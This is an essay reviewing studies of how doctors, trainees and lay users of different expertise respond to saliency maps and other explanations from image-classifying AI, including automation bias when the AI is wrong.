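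This supports the premise of the redundancy account, because a map that marks the relevant area points experts to where they already tend to look. But finding the place is only part of their advantage. The correlation between expertise and accuracy was 0.33 in detection tasks, 0.46 in tasks that required choosing between options, and 0.58 in problem solving. If experts were better mainly because they knew where to look, we might expect the correlation to be highest in detection, but it was lowest there. It was also lower when the picture came with text (0.35) than when it didn't (0.48), which suggests that novices got some of the meaning they lacked from the words.

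These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than the task or the text could explain the differences. The average study had only 11 experts, and 11 of the 73 datasets came from medicine, compared with 41 from sports.

*Inspecting the Retina* (Upadhyaya, 2026) shows both parts of the advantage in eye care. It tracked the eye movements of 37 optometry students and 10 optometrists, who had about seven years' experience on average, as they looked at 20 photographs of the back of the eye. They had up to 15 seconds to decide, without AI help, whether each eye was normal or had damage from diabetes. The optometrists were right 83% of the time and the students 70%. The optometrists spent more time looking at the blood vessels, and the students at the optic disk, the bright spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The optometrists' eyes also seemed to move in a more orderly way,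 although this was a subjective judgement.

Both groups also had to say whether each photograph showed a left or a right eye. This time everyone looked at the optic disk and the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and the optometrists were no more accurate than the students. Highlighting those landmarks would presumably have helped nobody. The students lacked expertise in only one of the two tasks, even though both used the same photographs.

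Students who made more fixations tended to diagnose more accurately (r = 0.54), but the link was not significant among optometrists. The fourth-year students were the most accurate, so training may have both improved their diagnoses and taught them to search more thoroughly. Still, the correlation raises the possibility that a map could harm beginners by ending their search too early.

The 2025 melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues is more directly relevant because the dermatologists used an AI. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. Among the 46 dermatologists who remained after the researchers removed outliers, the correlation between experience and number of fixations was −0.44 when they saw only the AI's verdict and −0.31 when they also saw its explanation. The paper also describes an earlier experiment without AI, in which experts looked at skin lesions fewer times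 than novices.

With 46 people, the drop from −0.44 to −0.31 could easily be chance. If it is real, the experienced dermatologists may have had to spend extra time on explanations they didn't need, as the redundancy account predicts, or they may have looked longer because they could use them.

The correlations also depended on the equipment. Among 23 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye tracker, they were −0.78 with the verdict and −0.61 with the explanation. Among the 23 tracked by webcam, neither was significant, and the paper lists the one with the explanation as +0.37. Unless a minus sign is missing, the more experienced dermatologists in that group tended to look more often.

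Explanations added about 2.5 fixations per image when the dermatologists agreed with the AI (from 14.2 to 16.7) and about 3 when they disagreed (from 19.6 to 22.7), possibly because there was more on the screen. A fixation count doesn't show whether someone was reading a label, checking an outline or searching for something else. It is also a poor guide to who benefits, since years of experience predicted fewer fixations but not how much accuracy improved.

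### Familiar and unfamiliar material

Most adults are experts at recognising cars, so an experiment using traffic scenes can show what a map adds when everyone knows the material. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, asked 68 people aged 18 to 30 to predict how an AI would behave when searching road photographs for vehicles. In a training phase, everyone saw which vehicles the AI had found, which it had missed, and what it had mistaken for a vehicle. Some also saw saliency maps.

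After training, people were better at predicting the AI's false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the AI's output, but no better at predicting which vehicles it would miss. The maps made no significant difference to any of these three tasks.

The researchers suspect that the participants were already looking at the features that mattered to the AI. To test this, they gradually hid either the parts of each image that people had looked at most or the parts that the saliency map marked, and measured how quickly the AI's confidence fell. On average, it fell about equally quickly in both cases, and the two rates were correlated across images (0.79 in one task and 0.53 in the other). People also looked in similar places during training whether or not they had maps.

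This fits the milder form of the redundancy account, which predicts that unnecessary guidance is useless but harmless. However, Qi and colleagues had no participants who were unfamiliar with cars, so they couldn't show that such people would have gained more. Maps might also have failed to help with missed vehicles for a simpler reason, which is that current methods usually highlight nothing for an object the AI didn't detect.

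The task was AI-focused too, which exposes a gap in the redundancy account. In that account, a map points to the fracture or the car, but a saliency map marks what influenced the model. An expert may know exactly where the fracture is and still not know whether the model used it. Qi and colleagues note that maps did help people predict the AI's output in earlier studies of image classifiers. They suggest that classifiers rely on different features from people, in which case even an expert would learn something from the map. Whether a map is redundant would then depend on both the viewer's expertise and how closely the model's evidence matches the viewer's.

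Another problem with comparing experts and novices is that they differ in more than knowledge. Senior doctors are older, more confident, and perhaps more sceptical of software. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided this by giving the same 96 people both familiar and unfamiliar material. The participants, who were native English speakers, judged whether an AI had correctly read handwritten digits. Half of the digits were the usual 0 to 9, and half were in Kannada, a script from southern India. Participants first saw a typical version of each digit. Then, for each handwritten digit, they saw the AI's answer and, as an explanation, three similar examples from its training data.

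| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, participant recognised this | almost 100% | 90% |
| AI wrong, participant recognised this | 77% | 43% |
| Time spent when AI was right | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time spent when AI was wrong | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages leave out answers at the midpoint of the five-point scale, which people chose more often for Kannada. On average, they rated the AI's Kannada mistakes close to that midpoint, so they were mostly unsure.

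Ford and Keane think the participants didn't know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different digit. English speakers know that a 2 with a loop at the bottom is still a 2, but they don't know which loops matter in Kannada. The newly qualified doctor has the same problem with the sunken corner of the vertebra, because he can see it but doesn't know whether it is within the normal range. A finer map wouldn't help him, though a few pictures of normal and abnormal wedging might.

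This fits the interpretation account, but the experiment doesn't show that explanations help experts more. Everyone saw the examples every time, so the gap between 77% and 43% might have been just as large without them. The explanations were also examples of similar cases rather than saliency maps. The difference in knowledge was extreme, too. People had read one script since childhood and had never learned the other, whereas both groups of doctors in the spine experiment were practising specialists.

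Participants rated the examples as more helpful for familiar digits than for Kannada digits when the AI was right (4.8 vs. 4.4 out of 5). Taken literally, these ratings count against the redundancy account, because people need little help to read familiar digits. Ford and Keane suspect that people simply gave higher ratings when the task was easy.

### Maps as teaching aids

The experiments with doctors tested how well they did while they could see the explanation. A doctor who makes a better diagnosis with a red patch on the screen may be no better the next day without it. To find out whether someone has learned anything from a map, researchers have to remove it and test the person on new images.

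Roads, Mozer and Busey (2016), in *Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise*, tried to teach beginners where to look when comparing fingerprints. They recorded where an expert looked on each pair of prints, then highlighted those areas from moment to moment as the beginners viewed the same pair. Before and after this training, the beginners inspected pairs of prints without highlighting and decided whether they matched. A statistical model that had learned to distinguish expert from novice eye movements rated their gaze as more expert-like after training, including on prints they hadn't trained with. This suggests that highlighting can change where people look even after it is removed.

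Looking in the right places is only the *F* in the earlier calculation, though. A beginner could follow an expert's path across two fingerprints without knowing which differences rule out a match. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) came closer to teaching recognition as well in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*. They taught people difficult visual categories, giving feedback that showed both the category and automatically generated highlights of the image parts responsible for it. On average, these learners did better on a test than people taught with existing methods, which typically give only the category.

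This suggests that maps could be used for teaching, which is compatible with both accounts. If novices can't interpret a highlighted location, repeatedly seeing such locations paired with the right answers may teach them to. The expertise reversal effect would then be a reason to remove the highlights as learners improve.

The map that helps most with today's diagnosis may also be the wrong one for training. If a trainee sees it before he answers, he doesn't have to search for the fracture himself, which is one of the things he needs to practise. Showing it afterwards as feedback makes him search first and then lets him check where he went wrong. A hospital would probably prefer this for training, but want the map shown before the diagnosis to help the patient.

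What trainees learn also depends on where the highlights come from. Chanda and colleagues suggest showing trainees recordings of experts' eye movements, much as Roads and colleagues did. An AI's saliency map would teach trainees to look at the parts of the image the model relied on. If the map largely misses the fracture, as the maps Pe and colleagues tested seemed to, trainees could learn to look in the wrong places.

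## What do specialists ask for beyond the location of the evidence?

Finer grids and familiar colours can improve a saliency map, but another kind of explanation might help doctors more. In studies comparing several kinds of explanation, saliency maps have often ranked last. However, most of these studies recorded only people's opinions, and people don't always perform best with the explanation they prefer.

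### What neurosurgeons missed

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries about an AI that outlines important structures on the camera image during pituitary surgery. Surgeons use the camera to reach the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, through the nose, and have to avoid the carotid arteries on either side.

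Each surgeon saw the same still image with these outlines and, in random order, five possible additions. They rated each one on how satisfying, detailed and useful it was, and on how well it conveyed the AI's workings and accuracy:

| Addition | What it shows | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the AI is about each part of a structure, in colour | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | How sure the AI is about each structure, as a percentage | 4.08 |
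| Scene similarity score | How closely the image resembles the AI's training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | Which regions most influenced the AI | 3.62 |

The saliency map scored significantly lower than both certainty displays, but not significantly lower than the other two options. When the surgeons ranked all the options, they didn't place the saliency map significantly above the plain outlines (p = .071).

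One surgeon objected that the saliency map shows where the AI is looking but not whether it is confident. Another said it concentrated on the most obvious boundaries and neglected the transitional areas between structures, where surgery is most dangerous. The certainty map did mark one such area, showing low certainty along the inner edge of the carotid artery. One surgeon took this as a warning not to follow the outline too closely there.

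However, Khan and colleagues drew these displays by hand in ordinary graphics software, using made-up but plausible values. The complaint about dangerous areas therefore applies to one illustration, and a computed saliency map might have marked different places.

The task also put the saliency map at a disadvantage, because the outlines already showed the location of each structure. A map can add more to the output of a fracture classifier, which gives only a label and a probability. The colours may have been another disadvantage, since dark blue marked the most influential regions, whereas blue traditionally marks the least influential ones.

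The sample included 32 consultants or attending surgeons, 13 residents and two fellows. Twenty had performed this operation for one to five years, and 12 for more than ten. But the paper reports ratings only for the whole group, so it can't show whether senior surgeons disliked saliency maps more than junior ones did. Some participants thought the similar images could teach less experienced colleagues about variations in anatomy, but the survey didn't test what those colleagues need.

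### What radiologists ask for at different stages

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, did compare answers by seniority. They surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents who worked with several types of scan. About 14 of the radiologists had more than ten years' experience. Participants selected the features that would make an AI model explainable to them:

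| Feature | Residents | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that rely on relevant image features | 70% | 86% |
| Heatmaps | 65% | 79% |
| Standard radiological terms and scoring systems | 0% | 86% |

Senior radiologists asked for heatmaps at least as often as residents did (11 of 14 seniors and 13 of 20 residents), though the difference could easily be due to chance. If experts found heatmaps redundant, we might have expected fewer of them to ask for one.

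In the last row, 12 of 14 senior radiologists but none of the 20 residents chose explanations that use a classification system such as BI-RADS, which radiologists use for findings in breast images. This difference is far too large to be chance. Perhaps senior radiologists want the AI's reasoning in the terms they use in their own reports. The residents' result is still odd, since they learn these systems during training, but they may have understood the question differently.

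This is the clearest sign in these surveys that experience changes what people ask for, but it concerns vocabulary and does not bear directly on a map's granularity or colours.

Stated requirements don't always predict what people would accept. In Ketabi and colleagues' survey, 42 of the 46 participants said explainability was necessary for trust. Yet most also said a model without explanations could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. The survey didn't offer uncertainty as a type of explanation, which Ketabi and colleagues list as a limitation. In another question, participants ranked a model's confidence above the quality of its explanations when judging its output.

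Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, compared visual, textual and combined explanations of chest X-rays. Their 33 participants were mostly early in their careers. About half were assistant physicians, five were medical students, and only about four worked in radiology. They rated eight types of explanation, as well as no explanation, from 1 to 5. These are the results for the single explanations and the best combination:

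| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

Participants rated the heatmap worse than no explanation on everything except completeness. But they liked the box, which also marks a region, so part of their objection must have been to the heatmap itself rather than to being shown a location. A heatmap colours whatever influenced the network, so the doctor has to decide where the important part begins and ends, whereas a box looks like something a colleague might draw around a suspicious area.

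Wagner and Schlippe don't report the ratings by seniority. But the group included few radiologists and still gave heatmaps a low score, which suggests that non-specialists are dissatisfied with heatmaps too.

### Four other ways to explain one X-ray

In the earlier example of the woman who fell off a ladder, a fine-grained saliency map marked the sunken corner of her vertebra as evidence of a fracture. A surgeon can see the corner, but she doesn't know how far to trust the AI or what it detected there.

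Suppose the AI also outlined the damaged bone. An uncertainty map, like the certainty map the neurosurgeons preferred, could show high certainty about the front corner but low certainty about whether the damage extended to the back of the vertebra. The surgeon would then know which part to check on a CT scan. A saliency map doesn't show how reliable the answer is, because a region can strongly influence even a very uncertain answer.

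A certainty value can be hard to act on, though. One neurosurgeon asked whether 75% was enough to drill next to the carotid artery. An AI can also be confident and wrong. Khan and colleagues point out that the certainty scores already in use during surgery measure how ambiguous an image is to the model, not how familiar it is, so the score might be high for an X-ray unlike anything in the training data.

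Another option is to name the clinical features, as the melanoma system did. The screen might list "loss of height at the front" and "step in the bone's outline". The surgeon could then check each feature and reject the verdict if there was no step. With the saliency map alone, she has to guess what the AI found, and other doctors might guess differently.

Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, found that even radiologists often disagree about what a saliency map has highlighted. They asked 36 radiologists, with an average of 11.5 years' experience, to describe the highlighted areas on saliency maps for 20 lung scans. The radiologists who labelled an area all agreed on its basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five of the 41 areas.

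This was a strict standard, because one dissenter broke the agreement. Average agreement ranged from 50% to 72%, depending on whether the case was cancer and whether the AI had classified it correctly. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan, when they would normally scroll through the neighbouring slices to tell a nodule from a vessel. Still, even with the location marked, these specialists often disagreed about what was there.

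The AI could instead show similar cases, such as two earlier X-rays with confirmed fractures and one of a healthy person with a slightly wedge-shaped vertebra. The surgeon could then compare the new X-ray with these.

Prototype models compare each part of an image with typical parts from their training images and base their predictions on the similarity. A Grad-CAM map, by contrast, is computed after the prediction. One neurosurgeon noted, however, that a model can score two scenes as highly similar even when they differ in ways that matter for the operation.

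The explanation may also misrepresent how the model works. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analysed 101 studies of prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 provided explanations based on image parts or similar cases, and just four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

Finally, the AI could add text to a marked region. A box around the corner might come with the sentence "Mild loss of height with a step in the front edge, probably a recent fracture." The sentence links the evidence to the conclusion and can include severity and doubt. However, it takes the surgeon longer to read, and fluent wording can make a weak conclusion sound convincing.

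*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a similar trade-off from interviews with radiologists about an AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. The explanation closest to clinical reasoning built the most trust but took more mental effort. Another helped radiologists check individual lesions but didn't show why the AI had assigned a particular stage.

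### What birdwatchers asked for

People other than doctors have also found heatmaps too vague. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose users whose knowledge of birds ranged from beginner to ornithologist, and whose knowledge of AI also varied.

The researchers showed participants three real identifications, one right and two wrong, with mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: heatmaps, similar photographs, named features with numerical weights, and prototypes. The prototypes matched boxed parts of the user's photograph to parts of other photographs.

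Heatmaps had the most mixed reception. Ten people called them too coarse or uninformative, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird." They wanted the map to pick out a few distinctive features, as birdwatchers do.

Kim and colleagues list who made each comment, so readers can check whether knowledge of birds made a difference. Eight of the 13 people with medium or high domain expertise complained that the maps were too coarse, compared with two of the seven beginners. This fits the idea that experts want finer maps, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The interviews were also open-ended, so people who didn't mention coarseness may still have seen it as a problem.

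The app mistook a marsh wren for a house wren. One experienced birder, who also worked with AI, noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight the areas that distinguish wren species, such as the white eyebrow, which only the marsh wren has of the two. A beginner who didn't know about the eyebrow couldn't have noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight it.

Domain expertise also seemed to affect the words people wanted. Four participants, all with at least medium expertise, said that named features such as "long beak" were too general. One of them suggested birders' terms such as "rump" and "wingbars". This resembles the senior radiologists' request for standard terminology.

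But people at every level of expertise liked the prototypes. Fourteen of the 20 chose them as a favourite: four of the seven beginners, five of the six with medium expertise, and five of the seven with high expertise. Experts and novices may be happy with the same display even if their complaints differ somewhat.

Some differences had more to do with AI expertise than with domain expertise. People who knew little about AI tended to find the numerical weights overwhelming, while some who worked with AI wanted more numbers. An ornithologist and a beginner could therefore need the same simple display if neither knew much about AI.

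Everyone wanted information they could use. Fourteen people hoped the explanations would teach them to identify birds better themselves, while seven planned to use them to decide when to trust the app. Others wanted to know how to take photographs the AI could identify more easily. A heatmap over the whole bird doesn't help people learn to identify birds or take better photographs for the AI.

### Do people do better with what they prefer?

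Khan et al., Ketabi et al., and Kim et al. didn't measure whether any explanation made people more accurate. But Khan et al. cite later simulations suggesting that certainty displays can help surgeons decide when to trust an AI and can improve how they operate.

Wagner and Schlippe recorded diagnoses as well as ratings. For each type of explanation, participants saw one case in which the AI was right and one in which it was wrong. The heatmap, which had the worst ratings, also led to the most false diagnoses. With the popular combination of a box and a report, 32% of diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false. Because there were only two cases per explanation, a single difficult X-ray could have changed how the explanations ranked.

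A larger experiment found a clear gap between which explanations people preferred and how well they performed with them. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI's findings on chest X-rays. The participants were trained to read such images, but most were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both.

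Participants ranked the written explanations highest on average and the saliency maps lowest, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although they were equally accurate by design.

Across all the X-rays, the participants' own accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written explanations, the display they liked best, than with the saliency maps, which they liked least.

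Combining text and map worked best when the AI's right answers came with largely correct explanations and its wrong answers with poor ones. In those cases, people were 4.5 points more accurate with both than with the map alone, and 7.1 points more accurate than with the text alone. The map and the text seem to have supplied different information, which helped participants judge the AI's answers.

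Saliency maps may have ranked low partly because they were too coarse. The network's final grid had only 49 cells, the same number as the coarse maps in the spine experiment. If Kayser and colleagues used that grid for Grad-CAM, as researchers usually do, participants never saw a finer map, which they might have preferred.

A lower opinion of an AI can be appropriate. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of how explanations affected clinicians' trust in AI advice and related attitudes. Attitudes became more positive in four studies, became more negative in three, and didn't change in three. Some of the decreases occurred when the AI was explaining wrong advice, which clinicians should trust less.

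Ud Din and colleagues report that several studies link similar cases and named features to better performance as well as more favorable opinions. These findings are a reason to test the alternatives, but some clinicians do worse with them.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a prototype model with nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor. The participants estimated fetal age from each of 65 ultrasound images of the head, first without AI, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used boxes and heatmaps to show which parts of the image resembled parts of earlier images.

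Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. The last improvement was not significant, and it concealed large differences between people. Compared with the estimate alone, the explanation changed each participant's average error by this many days:

| Participants | Change in error (days) |
|---|---|
| Six who improved | −7.1, −7.1, −5.9, −2.8, −1.1, −0.2 |
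| Four who got worse | +0.4, +1.2, +4.4, +4.6 |

A paired test of these ten changes gives a p-value of about .35, so the average gain could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have contributed, since the explanation always came in the third round.

The participants' comments suggest why the results varied so much. One who improved by 7.1 days said the explanations increased their understanding and trust. The participant whose error rose by 4.4 days lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped revealing them, and did worse partly because of losing that useful information. Another complained that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the test image.

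Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier views of AI did not predict who would benefit, but with ten participants they could have missed a fairly strong link. No participant was an expert at this exact task, because sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart.

Participants' opinions were more informative once they had used the explanations. Those who found them helpful tended to be the ones whose estimates had improved (r = −0.74 with the change in error, p = .014). One exception was the participant whose error increased most, by 4.6 days, who said it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its answer.

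## Who is misled when the AI or its map is wrong?

Some participants in Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound experiment did worse with an explanation than without one. People often worry that explanations mislead beginners most, because beginners know too little to notice a mistake. If so, the harm from a wrong map could matter more for novices than the map's granularity or colours.

### How a map can cause an error

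Suppose the woman who fell off a ladder has no fracture. One of her vertebrae is slightly wedge-shaped, as many healthy ones are, and the AI mistakes it for a fracture. A doctor who saw only the word "fracture" might check the whole spine, find nothing and dismiss the verdict. If a saliency map marks the wedge-shaped corner, the doctor has a particular spot to inspect, one that does look a bit like a fracture. The map can feel like a second opinion, even though it comes from the same mistaken calculation as the verdict and adds no independent evidence.

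A map can also mislead by what it leaves unmarked. If the woman had two fractures and the map marked only the upper one, a doctor might confirm that one and stop searching.

This second problem is older than saliency maps. Computer-aided detection programs, which date from the 1980s in mammography, mark suspicious spots. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues found in 2004 that readers were more likely to miss a cancer if the program had failed to mark it than if they had no program. In 2013 they reanalysed the results of 50 readers. The program helped most of them slightly with the easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six readers are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason to doubt that only beginners are at risk.

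A wrong verdict and a wrong map are separate faults:

| | Map marks something that looks like evidence | Map marks something irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict is right | The doctor finds the fracture | The doctor may reject a correct verdict |
| AI's verdict is wrong | The mistake looks well supported | The doctor may notice the mistake |

If the AI calls a healthy spine fractured because of a surgical screw, a map that marks the screw accurately shows the model's mistake. A doctor who knows how classifiers go wrong can use the map to reject the diagnosis, so AI expertise helps more than domain expertise in this case. Domain expertise helps more if the map instead marks a wedge-shaped corner of a vertebra, because the doctor needs to know how much wedging is normal.

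### Heatmaps on healthy eyes

In an early experiment, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) found that heatmaps could cause overdiagnosis. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, on a five-level severity scale. For each photograph, a doctor worked alone, saw the AI's scores for the five grades, or saw those scores with a heatmap of how much each pixel had contributed.

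With the scores and the heatmap, doctors were more accurate than they were alone on patients who had retinopathy (p < .001) but less accurate on patients who didn't (p = .006). The results for detecting moderate or worse disease show a similar trade-off:

| | Alone | AI's scores | Scores and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes correctly detected | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Other eyes correctly cleared | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

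Most of the benefit came from the scores. If 200 out of 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, adding the heatmap would catch about two more of them and cause about five more false alarms. Both differences could be due to chance. A screening programme might still accept that trade-off, since untreated retinopathy can cause blindness and a false alarm usually means another appointment.

One possible reason for the overdiagnosis is that a heatmap can highlight spots even on a healthy retina, and a doctor who looks closely at one may think they see a lesion. This could happen even when the AI's scores correctly favour "no disease".

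The heatmaps did help somewhat. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a slightly different version of the dataset, with nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. On diseased eyes, the doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time alone, 56.9% with the scores and 61.5% with the heatmap as well. The heatmap was most useful when the AI's predictions were uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when there were easily missed signs such as scars from laser treatment.

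The benefit of AI assistance depended on the type of doctor. According to Medical Xpress' *Google research shows how AI can make ophthalmologists more effective* (2019), general ophthalmologists working alone were less accurate than the AI, and matched it with help. Retina specialists working alone were about as accurate as the AI, and began to outperform it with help. We would expect this if the generalists mostly deferred to the AI while the specialists combined its answers with their own knowledge. But these results cover accuracy with assistance in general, so they don't show which group the heatmaps misled on healthy eyes.

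Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019) reports that 70% of the photographs showed no retinopathy, so even a small increase in overdiagnosis would affect many people. However, Sayres and colleagues found that grading time fell during the experiment, most sharply with heatmaps. The doctors were still getting used to the heatmaps, and some of the overdiagnosis might have disappeared with practice.

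### Students and qualified radiographers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant looked for injuries in three sets of X-rays of the arm or hand, out of a pool of 21 sets. They judged the X-rays alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 sets, so participants saw plenty of bad advice. Their accuracy at each step was:

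| Participants | AI's verdict | X-rays alone | After heatmap | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified | Right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, students' scores fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, students gained 13.0 points and qualified radiographers 14.7. Students also reported changing their minds more often, both after the heatmap (23.5% against 14.3%) and after the verdict (32.7% against 19.3%). Qualified radiographers therefore seem to have been more selective, since they switched less often but gained at least as much from correct advice.

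The heatmap alone made students less accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. On X-rays that showed an injury, their accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.7% after they saw the heatmap. Across both groups, the fall in accuracy on injured patients was statistically significant (p = .015). Perhaps the colour was often in the wrong place and made students doubt an injury they had already noticed.

The difference between students and qualified radiographers is much less certain. Students gave only 53 final answers on the sets that the AI got wrong, and qualified radiographers gave 39, so the 5.3-point gap in their losses amounts to two or three answers. The published percentages are also averages across X-ray sets. If every answer counts equally, the losses are 6.4 and 4.1 points, a gap of only 2.3. Viewing conditions were also poor, since 43% of participants used a mobile phone.

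Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups, from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. The students seem to have noticed that the AI was unreliable, but they still changed their minds more often.

*Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested 12 radiographers with extra training in writing diagnoses. In 216 responses to the AI's feedback, they said they would keep their diagnosis in 179, might change it in 35, and would change it in two.

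The radiographers agreed with the AI's verdict on 26 of 30 sets of X-rays but often disagreed with its maps. In 66 of the 144 cases where a radiographer had located an abnormality, the heatmap matched none of the areas she had identified. It matched all of them in only 32. The AI may often have reached the right verdict with a map that looked wrong to an expert.

Trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the heatmap (0.58) than with agreement with the verdict (0.37). This is sensible if the radiographer is right, but it could be a problem if she is wrong, because a map that marks the real fracture will look wrong to someone who has settled on another spot. We can't tell how often that happened, because the experiment had no independent diagnosis and Rainey and colleagues used the participants' most common answer as the truth. We also don't know whether the experts were right to be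 so stubborn.

### Specialists who followed a wrong answer

Experienced doctors sometimes change their first diagnosis. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists, most with more than ten years' experience, to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces. The geneticists chose among five syndromes and "unaffected", first alone and then with the AI's probabilities. Thirteen also saw saliency maps and scores for the importance of the eyes, nose and mouth. The AI was wrong about six faces.

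| AI's prediction | Change in accuracy, AI alone | Change in accuracy, AI and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |

Wrong AI predictions lowered these geneticists' scores by about 21 points, and the maps barely reduced the drop. After a wrong prediction, the geneticists' confidence in their answers fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale with maps and 0.06 without. On average, the maps seem to have made them doubt their answers more without making them much more likely to reject the wrong prediction.

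The map may have done harm on one photograph, of a child with Kabuki syndrome. The AI predicted 22q11.2 deletion syndrome with a probability of 89.5%. Both groups became less accurate, and the decline was greater among those who saw the map. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which were a clue to the right diagnosis because they can have a characteristic appearance in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team suggested that many clinicians don't know about this feature and may have found the highlight distracting.

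In contrast, the map for a child with Noonan syndrome highlighted the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign, and the group with maps improved more. Both examples fit the interpretation account, in which a highlighted location helps only people who know what it means. However, Sümer and colleagues picked these two photographs because the groups differed so much on them.

The geneticists also became less accurate on the faces where they presumably needed the most help. On the nine faces with obvious features, both groups improved by about 14 points. On the nine with subtle features, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with the AI alone and by 8.3 points with maps. The researchers point out that an AI that struggles with subtle features may also produce maps that miss them.

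### How much does skill protect?

Two other experiments compared readers at three levels of experience, and the first used no maps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

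*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested something closer to a saliency map. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans with and without the AI's marks. Some marks were false alarms on harmless features that resembled an aneurysm. The two experiments grouped readers in the same way:

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Falsely marked scans rated normal: without AI | Falsely marked scans rated normal: with AI |
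|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Experience seems to have protected readers completely from the false aneurysm marks but only partly from the wrong mammogram suggestions. This might be because an expert can check a marked bulge and recognise it as a normal branch of the artery, while a suggested category for a whole mammogram doesn't show her where the AI might have gone wrong. But the aneurysm experiment had only nine readers, so a few unusually sceptical experts could have produced the same result.

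The mammogram figures also exaggerate the harm, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. Some of the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers could come from losing the help of a right suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

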